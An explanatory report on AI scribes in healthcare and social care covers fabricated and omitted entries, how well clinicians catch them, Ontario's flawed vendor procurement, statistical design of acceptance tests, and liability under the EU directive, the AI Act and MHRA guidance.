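Many interviewees valued the tools highly. One said AI had halved their workload, and another could see four times as many people in a month. Some had more time for their families or could give clients their full attention because they no longer had to take notes. At the same webinar, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, said staff in a pilot saved up to nine hours a week.

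Workers save more time if they check less, so a council that measures only hours saved would rate a worker who reads for two minutes above one who checks line by line. One manager in the study hoped that AI would let staff make two home visits a day instead of one, which would use up time they could have spent checking. In *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), an article about the study, the Institute's associate director argues that employers should protect some of the saved time for review.

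### Errors that patients noticed

Patients have also found errors that professionals had missed. Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients, collected 44 accounts from members of the public for *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). One patient, who was also a healthcare professional, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary. Staff eventually corrected it but told the patient it was a typo.

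The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes four more cases from a Healthwatch warning.

| What the record contained | What had happened | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| The patient had demyelination, a form of nerve damage | The test result was "null demyelination" | Omission |
| The wrong drug, with a similar name | The doctor had prescribed a different drug | Probably mistranscription |
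| Nothing about a repeat prescription for migraine | The consultant had told the patient to request one | Omission |
| Advice to continue taking Prozac | The doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it | Fabrication |

The Next Web's article concludes that nobody "was misled by a hallucinated fact", but the advice about Prozac fits that description. The lost "null" is an unusual omission because it left a false statement that a reader could question, whereas the missing migraine advice left no trace in the text.

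*Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) reports that Rebecca Green, a patient in Australia, read a letter from her urologist to her family doctor that said she was taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms. She had never taken them. The letter also suggested that the mushrooms might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney, so the false entry had already become part of the reasoning about her illness. Green was receiving compensation for a workplace injury and feared that a record of illegal drug use could affect her case.

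The urologist apologised and corrected the letter. She thought the error had arisen in dictation or transcription but could not work out how. The software may have misheard something or invented the drug use, but we can't tell which from Gefen's account.

A false entry can also lead to action before anyone questions it. Fortune (2025) reports that a London patient was invited to a diabetic eye screening because an AI-generated summary wrongly listed him as diabetic. The summary, produced by a tool called Annie, also contained a made-up hospital address. NHS officials called the incident a one-off human error.

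Patients can easily catch some of these mistakes. Green, for example, knew better than any doctor whether she had taken mushrooms. But a patient who reads "demyelination" in a letter may simply believe it, since the letter is meant to tell them what the test found. Working in healthcare probably helped the patient with the wrong diagnosis catch the error.

Patients also need to see the record and have some reason to doubt it. Healthwatch England commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026. Of the 2,795 who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe being used. Many of their doctors may not have used one, but patients whose doctors did would not have known to look for invented entries.

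The 44 accounts can't give an error rate, because people chose whether to take part and anyone who overlooked an error couldn't report it. Mistakes in medical records are also common without AI. About a quarter of adults in an earlier Healthwatch survey had spotted errors in their NHS records, according to Pharmacy Business' *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records*. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make more mistakes than clinicians do.

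### How much review catches

Clinicians catch many errors before signing. *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, an August 2025 survey of 1,003 British general practitioners, included 141 who used scribes. Of these, 45 (32%) reported seeing errors often or always, and 20 (14%) reported errors with significant or critical implications. Even so, 55% of the users rated the scribe's output better than standard notes.

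At the Gold Coast hospital service in Australia, which ran the small outpatient trial described earlier, 47% of staff who answered a survey had seen the scribe hallucinate. The invented details included drug allergies, blood pressure readings, living arrangements and smoking status, according to *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*.

That 47% is a share of people, not of notes. Only 43 of the 100 clinicians in the trial replied, so it represents about 20 of them. Clinicians used the scribe for an average of 75 consultations each. If fabrications occurred at random and everyone had an average workload, a clinician would need to notice one in only 0.84% of consultations to produce the same result:

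1 − (1 − 0.0084)^75 ≈ 47%

Some clinicians used the scribe far more than others, and about four of the 20 often saw fabrications. The true rate was probably above 0.84% for some of them.

To estimate what reviewers miss, someone has to find the errors by another route. In the study by Bergman and colleagues described earlier, unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of notes and an automated reviewer in 24.4%. If the automated reviewer was always right, and had also found everything the clinicians found, the clinicians missed about three-quarters of the faulty notes:

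1 − 6.2 / 24.4 ≈ 75%

If half of the automated reviewer's findings were false alarms, the share would fall to about 49%. These figures cover all kinds of error, and invented entries may be easier or harder to spot than other errors.

Planting errors in a controlled experiment avoids this uncertainty because the researchers know what a reviewer should find. They add false statements to some drafts, leave others unchanged, and count how many false statements remain after review. The unchanged drafts help identify reviewers who delete text indiscriminately, since someone who deleted half of every note would also remove many of the planted errors.

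To resemble ordinary practice, the experiment should have clinicians review drafts of their own consultations after a normal delay and with other work waiting. Their memory of the conversation is part of the safeguard. The planted errors should also be believable, because a reviewer who spots a claim that an officer turned into a frog might still accept an invented aspirin allergy.

### Why careful people miss invented entries

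An invented entry usually looks like the rest of the note. A tired doctor's own notes may contain abbreviations or half-finished sentences that show where to look again. A language model writes an invented line such as "Patient reports microdosing psilocybin" as smoothly as it writes the patient's age, so the reader can't tell from the wording which statement to question.

Readers are supposed to check the draft against their memory of the conversation, but that memory also fades. A medical officer in the Gold Coast trial recalled seeing a passage in a draft and not knowing whether the events in it had happened. "I'm just trusting what it wrote down if I can't recall the whole consultation," the officer said.

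The same officer also found that checking a draft thoroughly could take as long as writing the note, which would cancel out the time the software is meant to save. A University of Edinburgh review of 27 articles found that scribes tend to produce longer drafts than clinicians write themselves, according to the medical information service epocrates. The review also describes a shift from composing notes to editing them. A doctor editing a draft can approve a sentence without recalling the facts needed to write it.

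A pilot in Hawaii gives some idea of how much time clinicians have to check their notes. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026) followed 79 clinicians who used Abridge's scribe for three months. Among those who used it for most of their notes, average time spent on notes fell from 7.14 to 5.63 minutes per appointment, while note length rose from 5,741 to 6,121 characters.

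A note of that length has about 1,000 words, which take about four minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The average clinician could have read the note once, but would have had less than two minutes left to correct it, add missing facts and listen to any of the recording. Some of the text may have been routine and needed little attention, and a busy clinician may have had far less time than the average.

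People also learn to check less when drafts are usually correct. Suppose one draft in 100 contains an invented entry and a careful check takes ten minutes. A social worker who never missed an invented entry would need nearly 17 hours of checking, on average, to find each one. They would also find other errors, but most checks would find no invented entry, and skipping one would usually have no visible consequence. Another Gold Coast officer expected that people "won't be checking" once they got used to the scribe.

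If this is right, a more accurate scribe may make each remaining error more likely to pass review. Patients could still be better off, because there would be fewer errors to miss. If invented entries fell from 20 per 1,000 notes to 2, and the share that reviewers overlooked rose from 40% to 80%, the number that reached the record would fall from 8 to 1.6.

### What a signature proves

A signature shows who approved a text, but not whether they read it or what they compared it with.

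Suppose two social workers each review and sign 1,000 draft records, and 20 drafts in each set contain an invented statement. The first worker checks line by line and removes 16 of them, leaving four. The second skims and removes only four, so 16 remain. A judge or doctor who later reads one of the records can't tell from the signature whether it was checked line by line or skimmed.

Even so, 69% of adults in the Healthwatch poll said they would feel more comfortable with scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the output. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) is a study of attitudes to these tools in social care. At the CELCIS webinar, Meers described a survey experiment on the subject. The researchers randomly assigned carers in England to read about a care assessment in which the social worker either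 took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked the summary, or used the tool with no mention of a check.

Ratings fell sharply on nearly all the measures when the description didn't mention a check. With a check, the AI version scored higher than handwritten notes on some measures, including whether the process collected enough information for a fair decision, and lower on others, such as privacy. The carers were judging a description, and a council could give the same description if its check were a two-minute skim, so the experiment shows how much people value a check, not how well checking works.

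Some organisations require more than a signature. Morgan requires staff in Dumfries and Galloway to edit every note before copying it into the council's system. The rule makes them open the draft, but a worker could comply by correcting a comma and still leave an invented statement in place.

Morgan also wants managers to ensure records are personal to each family and don't look as though AI produced them. This may lead to better writing, since several social workers in the Ada Lovelace study found the AI's language cold or too academic. But rewriting a false statement in a warmer style leaves it false and removes a sign that might have prompted a later reader to check it. The Institute, by contrast, recommends that AI-generated care records be clearly identifiable.

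### Edits, time and replayed audio

Software could record much more about a review than the signature. The table uses an invented log to show what it could record for a letter like the one about Rebecca Green.

| Log entry | What an investigator could conclude |
|---|---|
| The first draft already mentioned mushrooms | The doctor did not add the statement while editing |
| The doctor opened the draft six hours after the appointment | She had to rely on a memory several hours old |
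| The draft was open for 20 seconds | She cannot have read all of a 600-word letter |
| She changed only the patient's title | She left the mushroom statement as the software wrote it |
| She did not play any audio | She did not check the statement against the recording |

A very short viewing time is strong evidence that nobody read the whole draft, but a long one is weaker evidence of a careful check, because the doctor may have left the draft open during a phone call.

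A lack of edits also doesn't show that a note is accurate. In the Hawaii pilot, clinicians reported that 104 of 494 rated notes (21.1%) needed no changes. Some of those notes were probably accurate, but a clinician who skimmed a faulty note would also have left it unchanged. Because the clinicians audited their own notes, the study can't distinguish accurate notes from faulty ones that were skimmed.

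The Gold Coast researchers compared 21 drafts with the final notes and reported that, on average, 58% of the wording matched. In the abstract, they describe this as 58% of outputs being accepted without modification, but it doesn't mean that doctors left 58% of the drafts unchanged.

In one of the trial's examples, the doctor deleted a scheduled colonoscopy from the draft plan and added a daily antibiotic that the draft had left out. Comparing the draft with the final version shows that somebody clearly worked on the plan, but not why they made these changes. The scribe may have invented the colonoscopy, or the doctor may have thought it unnecessary to repeat. The scribe may have missed the antibiotic, or the doctor may never have mentioned it aloud. A short reason attached to each deletion, such as "not said" or "not relevant", would help a hospital count fabrications.

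Some record systems already keep time logs. Harvey and colleagues obtained theirs from the software that held the patients' records, and the logs showed a smaller drop than the clinicians reported. The number of clinicians who reported spending at least eight hours a week on notes outside clinic hours fell from 25 to six. Among frequent users, logged time outside working hours fell only from 27.5 to 23.9 minutes a day, a change that could be due to chance. The two figures cover different groups, but the gap is a reason not to rely on people's own accounts of how long they spend checking.

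Of these records, the log of audio playback comes closest to showing that someone checked a particular statement against its source. If the log links each played clip to a sentence, a later reader can tell which statements the reviewer was able to check and which rested on memory. In Hawaii, though, Abridge deleted recordings after 30 days, so someone investigating a complaint two months later could not have played the clips.

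Detailed logs also have drawbacks. A social worker who knows the employer counts minutes may leave drafts open to look thorough. Constant monitoring would also add to the pressure on staff, many of whom adopted these tools to make their work bearable. An employer could reduce both problems by using the logs to study how well teams review drafts, and looking at an individual's log only after a serious error.

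Planted errors could serve the same purpose outside the laboratory. A hospital might add a believable false statement to a small random sample of drafts. Before each note entered the record, the software would remove the statement if the clinician had missed it. If clinicians caught 60 out of 100, the hospital could estimate their detection rate at 60%, give or take about ten percentage points. The Summit County sheriff's office found that planted errors took up too much time, but it used them to make deputies read their reports. Measuring a detection rate would require far fewer.

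### Giving patients the draft

Healthwatch wants doctors to tell patients when they use a scribe and to let them check the notes, according to The Next Web. A patient's check adds something that a second doctor's might not, because the patient knows their own history and was present at the appointment. If a clinician misses half of the invented entries and the patient misses 60% of them, the two together would miss:

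0.5 × 0.6 = 30%

This assumes that their mistakes are independent. If both tend to overlook the same dull but plausible sentences, they would miss more than 30%. A patient who reads the draft before the clinician sends it can also stop an error from spreading, whereas Green saw her letter after it had gone to her family doctor.

Some patients will find it much harder than others to catch errors in their notes and get them corrected. One person with a communication disability told Healthwatch that the AI-generated notes in the NHS app did not match what they remembered or had meant to say. They also felt that their doctors were unwilling to accommodate their needs. Someone in this position may spot an error and still fail to get it corrected, particularly if the recording is gone and the doctor has already signed the note.

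## Ontario's purchase of medical scribes

Doctors in Ontario can choose a medical scribe from a provincial list of approved vendors. All 20 vendors on the list when it took effect in April 2025 had made errors in the province's test. The Auditor General of Ontario's special report *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, published on 12 May 2026, explains how they still won approval.

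Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, ran the competition with the Ministry of Health, Ontario Health and OntarioMD. Doctors don't have to use a scribe, and they can buy one that isn't on the list. But few practices could test 20 products themselves. *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons to learn*, an article by two family doctors in Healthy Debate, says physicians were told that approved scribes met provincial requirements for clinical functions, privacy and data storage.

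### Two recordings for every vendor

Supply Ontario gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran the recordings through their scribes and sent back the notes, and medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health judged whether the notes were accurate and complete. The auditors read the evaluators' comments, without repeating the test, and counted how many of the 20 approved vendors had made each kind of error.

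| What the notes did | Vendors | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Added information or treatment suggestions that were not in the recording | 9 (45%) | Fabrication |
| Named a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 (60%) | Probably mistranscription |
| Missed key mental-health details in at least one test | 17 (85%) | Omission |
| Missed such details in both tests | 6 (30%) | Omission |

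The invented suggestions included blood tests and a referral for therapy. The evaluators also found the statement "no masses found", although nobody in the recordings had discussed masses.

The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026) summarises a meeting at which the Auditor General, Shelley Spence, presented the audit. The summary reports incorrect information for more than half of the vendors, hallucinations for 45% and omissions for 30%. The first two figures match the table's counts of 12 and nine vendors. The 30%, like the audit's own chart, includes only the six vendors that missed mental-health details in both tests and leaves out the 11 that missed them in one. The summary describes the testing as "subsequent", but it was part of the procurement.

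The figures count vendors, not notes. With two notes from each vendor, there were 40 notes in all, and the number with missing mental-health details was:

11 + (2 × 6) = 23, or 57.5%

The audit doesn't report how many vendors fabricated something in both notes, so between nine and 18 of the 40 notes (23% to 45%) contained a fabrication. Every scribe processed the same recordings, so one unclear drug name could have caused all 12 wrong drugs. The result therefore doesn't mean that scribes get 60% of prescriptions wrong.

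### How the vendors passed

In the first stage of the competition, vendors declared that their products met the requirements. In the second, they could earn up to 530 points and needed 371 for approval.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 |
| Security | 93 | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
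| Clinical format, such as note templates | 47 | 43 |
| Price, training and ease of use | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Controls against bias | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

Accuracy made up 3.8% of the points, which press reports round to 4%. A vendor's presence in Ontario counted for almost eight times as much. No criterion in this stage had a minimum score, so a vendor could make up for inaccurate notes with points from other criteria. If the average approved vendor had scored zero for accuracy, it would still have had 393 points. A vendor could have scored zero for accuracy, security and bias controls and still passed with 407 points.

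The Auditor General of Ontario recommended giving more weight to accuracy, security, privacy and bias, and setting minimum scores for them. Supply Ontario rejected the added weight but accepted the minimum scores. The minimums are probably the more useful change, because a vendor that scores below one can't make up for it with points for having an office in Toronto. However, Supply Ontario replied that the minimums will emphasise security and privacy, and didn't mention accuracy.

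Eleven of the 20 vendors also supplied no independent security audit or certification, and five supplied no assessments of security threats and privacy risks. The rules let bidders give a date by which they would provide such documents. Yet Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123*, the web page for the approved list, states that vendors had to provide at least one security certification.

A security certificate would not have revealed fabrications, but evidence on bias might have revealed them, since a scribe may make more errors when a patient has an unfamiliar accent. Supply Ontario asked vendors to describe how they controlled bias but did not ask for test results.

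It also relied on the vendors' word for the notes themselves. They produced the notes on their own premises and signed a statement that they had not edited them. A vendor could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. If a scribe fabricates something in 30% of its notes, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one clean note in three attempts is:

1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97%

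Nine vendors submitted notes with fabrications anyway, so they either didn't try this or didn't notice the errors.

Giancola and Vescera's *How an approved medical transcription tool is linked to an AI-generated news website* gives another reason to check vendors' claims. The website of one approved scribe, ADGScribe, quoted praise from two doctors, but the reporters found no record that either was a registered physician in Canada. The company did not answer their questions. The testimonials are not evidence of how accurate the scribe's notes are.

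### Replies to the audit

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, said that medical practitioners would always review the notes and that the errors had arisen only in testing, according to CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*. Spence replied that her own doctor was already using a scribe. In June, a spokesperson for the health minister told Giancola and Vescera that about 5,000 Ontario physicians were using scribes and that there were no known reports of patient harm.

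The errors arose during acceptance testing, which is meant to keep faulty products off the list, but all of these vendors got onto it. The audit doesn't report whether any of them fixed the faults before being listed.

Crawford's point about review has some merit, but earlier studies found that clinicians also miss many errors. OntarioMD advised doctors to check their notes, but the province did not require scribes to make doctors confirm they had. The audit recommended making this confirmation mandatory. Supply Ontario agreed to find out whether vendors could add it, though a doctor could click to confirm without reading the note.

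Other critics argued that the results were out of date. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), health consultant Will Falk objected that the audit examined a 2024 procurement and did not address current use. In Glauser's *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (2026), Henry Li, an emergency physician who helped develop a scribe for Alberta's health service, said that models had become much more accurate since then.

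They are probably right that today's products would do better, but without a new test we don't know how much better, and some errors persist. Nihal Haque, a Toronto geriatrician who considers his scribe highly accurate, told Glauser that it had recorded a patient as abstaining from alcohol when the patient had two drinks a week. Haque corrected the note.

In January 2026, before the audit came out, Supply Ontario (2026) invited new vendors to apply for the list. Existing vendors could not apply, so this round did not retest them. Canadian Healthcare Network's *AI scribe colossus from Down Under gains foothold in Canada* (2026) counted 18 scribes on the list that month. The list now has 29 vendors.

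Supply Ontario told the auditors that all current contracts now require annual security reports. In future purchases it will require bias test results and consider live demonstrations, which a national program run by Canada Health Infoway has already used. France Gélinas, the opposition's health critic, wants every approved vendor to reapply. The auditors will check progress after two years and again after five.

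### What two notes can show

A single invented blood test proves that a scribe can fabricate, so two recordings can be enough to reveal the problem, but they are far too few to show that a scribe is safe.

Suppose a scribe fabricates something in a share p of its notes. If the notes are independent, the chance that n of them are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

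(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. It fails for two notes, where the exact formula gives 78%. The evaluators recorded no fabrications for 11 of the approved vendors, but each of those results is compatible with a scribe that fabricates something in three-quarters of its notes.

The test can't reliably separate good vendors from bad ones either. If all 20 scribes were equally accurate and fabricated something in 26% of their notes, the expected share caught by two recordings would be:

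1 − (1 − 0.26)² ≈ 45%

The audit found this share. The scribes probably differed in quality, but a doctor who picked one of the 11 with no recorded fabrications may have picked one that avoided them by chance. Giving accuracy more points would not have solved this problem, because the extra points would have depended on the same two notes.

### A better acceptance test

The buyer first has to decide how many fabrications it will tolerate. Infoway's program covers about 1.2 million consultations a month across Canada, according to the C.D. Howe Institute. At that volume, if 1% of drafts contained an invented statement, clinicians would have to catch about 12,000 such drafts a month.

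A scribe needs 300 clean notes to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, since 3/300 = 1%. But a rule that allows no failures would also reject many good products. The table gives the chance of passing under three rules.

| Notes with a fabrication in normal use | 2 notes, none with a fabrication | 300 notes, none with a fabrication | 1,000 notes, at most 4 with a fabrication |
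|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 1% | 98% | 5% | 3% |
| 0.2% | 99.6% | 55% | 95% |

The rule with 300 notes keeps out most scribes with a 1% rate, but it also fails nearly half of those with a 0.2% rate. The rule with 1,000 notes separates the two groups well. But at ten minutes a note, checking 1,000 notes from each of 20 vendors would take over 3,300 hours.

A short first round would save most of that time. The buyer could spend 100 hours checking 30 notes from each vendor and drop any vendor whose notes contained a fabrication. A scribe that fabricates something in 26% of its notes would have almost no chance of passing, while one that does so in 0.2% of its notes would have a 94% chance. If five vendors remained, the full test would take about 830 more hours.

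These calculations assume that reviewers find every fabrication. If they find only half, the bound for a clean result doubles to 6/n, and 300 clean notes show only that the rate is below about 2%. The buyer could estimate how many fabrications reviewers miss by planting some in the notes. It should also define an error before the review starts, since changing the instructions greatly changed the count in the three-scribe audit.

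The bound applies only to consultations like those in the test. A thousand recordings of the same few actors in a quiet studio would reveal little about the scribe's accuracy with a patient who has a strong accent in a noisy clinic. The sample should therefore reflect the mix of patients, specialties and rooms in which doctors will use the scribe. A second set of recordings could cover situations known to cause errors, such as an inaudible answer about allergies or a long silence while the doctor types. The buyer should report those results separately, because mixing them in would distort the estimate for ordinary visits.

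Wrong drugs and omissions need their own limits. For drugs, the buyer should count prescriptions instead of notes, because many consultations don't include a prescription. If a scribe gets the drug name right in all of 300 prescriptions, its error rate for drug names is probably below 1%.

The buyer should run the scribes itself, once per recording, on recordings the vendors have never heard, so that vendors cannot pick the best of several attempts. The live demonstration that the auditors recommend would also prevent this, but a demonstration with two consultations would have the same statistical weakness as Ontario's test.

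Approval also needs an expiry date, because a vendor may replace its speech recogniser or language model several times before Ontario's arrangement ends in April 2028. Supply Ontario expects scribes to delete their notes once the doctor has reviewed them and uploaded the final version, so the province can't rely on old drafts to check whether an update made a product worse. It could instead keep some of its test recordings secret and retest products on them after each major update.

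## Who is answerable when a component invents an input

Suppose a doctor pauses to type, and an AI scribe's speech recogniser transcribes the silence as "I'm allergic to aspirin." The scribe's language model puts the allergy in the draft note, the doctor signs the note, and the hospital's software copies the allergy to the patient's record. Eight months later, the patient has a heart attack. An agent that recommends emergency treatment reads the record and leaves out aspirin. The staff follow its recommendation, and the patient's heart suffers more damage than it would have with aspirin.

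This case is made up, but speech recognition has already contributed to patient harm. *Beyond human ears* cites two cases involving older dictation software. In one, "normal vascular flow" became "no vascular flow", and the patient had an unnecessary procedure. In the other, a mistake about a tumour's location led to surgery on the wrong site.

Five parties could have prevented the harm in the aspirin case.

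| Party | What it knew | What it could have done | What evidence it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the recogniser | The model sometimes writes words during silence | Train the model on silence and publish its fabrication rate | Test results, but often nothing from this visit |
| Scribe vendor | Published research and its own tests | Filter out silence and link each allergy to its audio | Audio, transcript and first draft, until it deletes them |
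| Hospital | The vendor's claims and reports from staff | Test the scribe and give doctors time to check notes | Signed note and access logs |
| Signing doctor | What the patient said, while the memory lasted | Play the clip or ask the patient | Their own recollection |
| Operator of the agent | The record listed an aspirin allergy | Make the agent ask staff to confirm the allergy | Log of the agent's input and recommendation |

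The recogniser's maker may know how often its model fails but knows nothing about this patient, while the doctor who met the patient probably doesn't know how often the product invents an allergy. The agent's log will show a sensible recommendation based on a false entry. This gives the agent's operator a good defence, unless the entry carried a mark such as "unchecked" that the agent ignored.

### Compensation under the EU's new directive

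If the patient lived in the EU, their best claim against the companies would probably come under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). The patient would have to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive explicitly counts software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it online. The 1985 law it replaces left unclear whether software counted.

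A recogniser inside a scribe is a component. If the recogniser is defective and makes the scribe defective, the patient can claim the full amount from either manufacturer. If the scribe vendor pays all of it, the vendor can try to recover money from the recogniser's maker, unless that maker is a small company and the vendor agreed in advance not to.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and a court must consider how people can be expected to use it. The preamble gives the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. A tired doctor who skims a draft is much like that operator, so a vendor will struggle to argue that its scribe was safe if doctors read every line. The doctor's mistake doesn't reduce what the vendor owes the patient, and the vendor can't limit that liability by contract.

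The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. This includes the heart damage but not a purely financial loss from a false entry. An EU patient in Rebecca Green's position, afraid that a record of drug use would affect her compensation, could claim under the directive only if she also suffered a covered harm. The false entry corrupts her data, but the directive excludes data used for professional purposes, which probably include hospital records.

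A vendor might also argue that a false note is only information, which the directive does not treat as a product. The patient could answer that the defective product is the software that wrote the note. The patient's reading seems better, but no court has yet applied the directive.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A scribe already on sale stays under the old law unless the vendor later modifies it substantially. Where product-safety rules set no threshold, a modification counts as substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. Replacing the recogniser might qualify if the new one fabricated more, but a routine update probably would not.

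### Proving the defect after the audio has gone

The patient has three years to start a claim from when they learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. But a scribe vendor may delete its transcripts after 14 days and keep no audio. In the aspirin case, the transcript would have been deleted more than seven months before the heart attack.

Under the directive, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can also presume a defect in four situations.

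| Ground for presuming a defect | How it might apply to the aspirin allergy |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose evidence it holds | Probably doesn't help if the vendor deleted the audio on schedule |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Helps if the law required the scribe to keep logs and it did not |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage | An invented sentence may qualify, but the patient must first show that nobody said it |
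| Proof is excessively difficult and a defect is likely | Probably the patient's best chance |

For the last of these, the patient could show pharmacy records of aspirin they had taken safely, along with research on how recognisers behave during silence. They would not have to explain how the recogniser works. The vendor could still rebut the presumption, for example with a first draft showing that the doctor added the allergy by hand. A vendor that deletes its drafts loses this defence too.

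If the patient sues only the vendor, the directive does not entitle the patient to evidence from the hospital, which may hold the only surviving log. National rules decide whether the patient can get that evidence.

### Whether OpenAI's warning shifts responsibility

OpenAI advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts", but it released the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use it for any purpose and disclaims all warranties. The warning is not a condition of the licence, so a vendor can build a medical scribe on Whisper without breaching the licence.

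A vendor that had read the warning could hardly call an invented allergy unforeseeable. It would be reasonable to ask whether the vendor had addressed the risk, for example by filtering out silence or testing the scribe on long pauses.

The warning protects OpenAI less. Under the directive, a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe, and courts must consider foreseeable use. Medical use was foreseeable by October 2024 at the latest, when reporters found that tens of thousands of clinicians were using a scribe based on Whisper. Patients bear the risk and would never have seen the warning.

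Open distribution may protect OpenAI more, because the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the patient can claim from that company but not from the software's original developer. OpenAI gives Whisper away but also sells transcription, so a court would have to decide whether the free release was part of its business. Versions of Whisper released before 9 December 2026 would normally fall under the old law anyway.

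A practical reason to treat the free and paid versions differently is that OpenAI can update its paid service for every customer at once, but can't add a filter to a copy that a vendor downloaded three years ago. The vendor may also run the model on software such as vLLM, without Whisper's own filter for silence. The directive lets a component maker escape liability if it proves that the design of the final product caused the defect, and OpenAI could argue that in this case.

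A developer that gives a model away can still provide more than a general warning. It could publish how often each version transcribes silence, music or noise as words, and which settings reduce the rate, so that vendors would know what to test and fix.

### The AI Act's duties and current dates

The EU's AI Act sets rules for companies before any harm occurs and leaves compensation to other laws. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. A scribe could count as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs approval from an outside body, or a safety component of one. A scribe that only drafts notes for a doctor to review may well not count as high-risk.

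The EU postponed these duties in the summer of 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the following dates.

| Systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, including some in policing and employment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |

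A high-risk system already on the market before the rules apply to it does not have to comply unless its design changes significantly. This exemption does not cover systems for public authorities. A private hospital could therefore keep using an older scribe for years without these protections.

*Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, notes that the same regulation narrows the definition of a safety component. Software that only assists users or improves performance will not automatically count as one, provided its failure doesn't endanger anyone. A scribe that records a false allergy does endanger someone, even if its vendor calls it a convenience.

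The European Commission has also proposed moving medical devices to the part of the Act where most of its duties do not apply directly. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, quotes the proposal in its comments on the medical device rules. The summer's regulation moved machinery to that part but not medical devices.

For a high-risk scribe, the Act requires automatic logs, instructions that state the system's accuracy, and a design that lets people oversee it. The hospital must assign competent people to that oversight and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. In the aspirin case, a hospital that kept the logs for exactly six months would have met the minimum but deleted them two months before the heart attack.

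Article 25 requires the vendor of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the supplier of each AI component, covering the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models. Whisper only transcribes and translates speech, so it probably isn't a general-purpose model. A vendor can therefore demand information from the supplier of a recogniser it pays for, but has to do its own testing if it downloads Whisper.

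Under the same article, a company that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one can normally get information and access from the original provider. The provider doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. A warning can therefore relieve a developer of a duty under the AI Act even though it would not make a defective product safe under the liability directive. OpenAI's advice about "decision-making contexts" may be too general to have this effect. The 2026 regulation added fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching these duties.

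### Device status in Britain

The EU's new directive does not apply in Great Britain, where the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decides which products count as medical devices. On 29 July 2026, the MHRA published guidance on scribes, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*. Whether a scribe counts as a medical device depends mainly on the purpose the manufacturer states in the product's instructions and advertising.

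| Product | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review | No |
| Suggests codes for conditions mentioned aloud, for review | No |
| Summarises a consultation, and the advertising claims it guides diagnosis and improves outcomes | Yes |
| Suggests diagnoses | Yes |
| Saves transcripts and orders tests without a clinician's review | Yes |

The scribe in the aspirin case would not be a medical device if its maker presented it as a way to draft notes. Inventing an allergy would not change its status, because the MHRA does not treat unintended output as a new purpose. The MHRA does expect manufacturers to reduce known risks such as hallucination through design before they rely on warnings, which it calls "the lowest level of risk reduction".

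The Royal College of Physicians is concerned that the guidance leaves too much responsibility with individual clinicians and hospitals, and that regulators could treat similar products differently because of how they are marketed. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates object to making clinicians judge the accuracy of products they aren't trained to assess.

The MHRA's approach is consistent with how it treats other software. It doesn't count a program that reproduces a medical textbook as a device either, even though doctors use it to make decisions. But the RCP's second point is a good one about fabrication, because two of the MHRA's examples do the same thing and differ only in their advertising, so they would invent allergies equally often.

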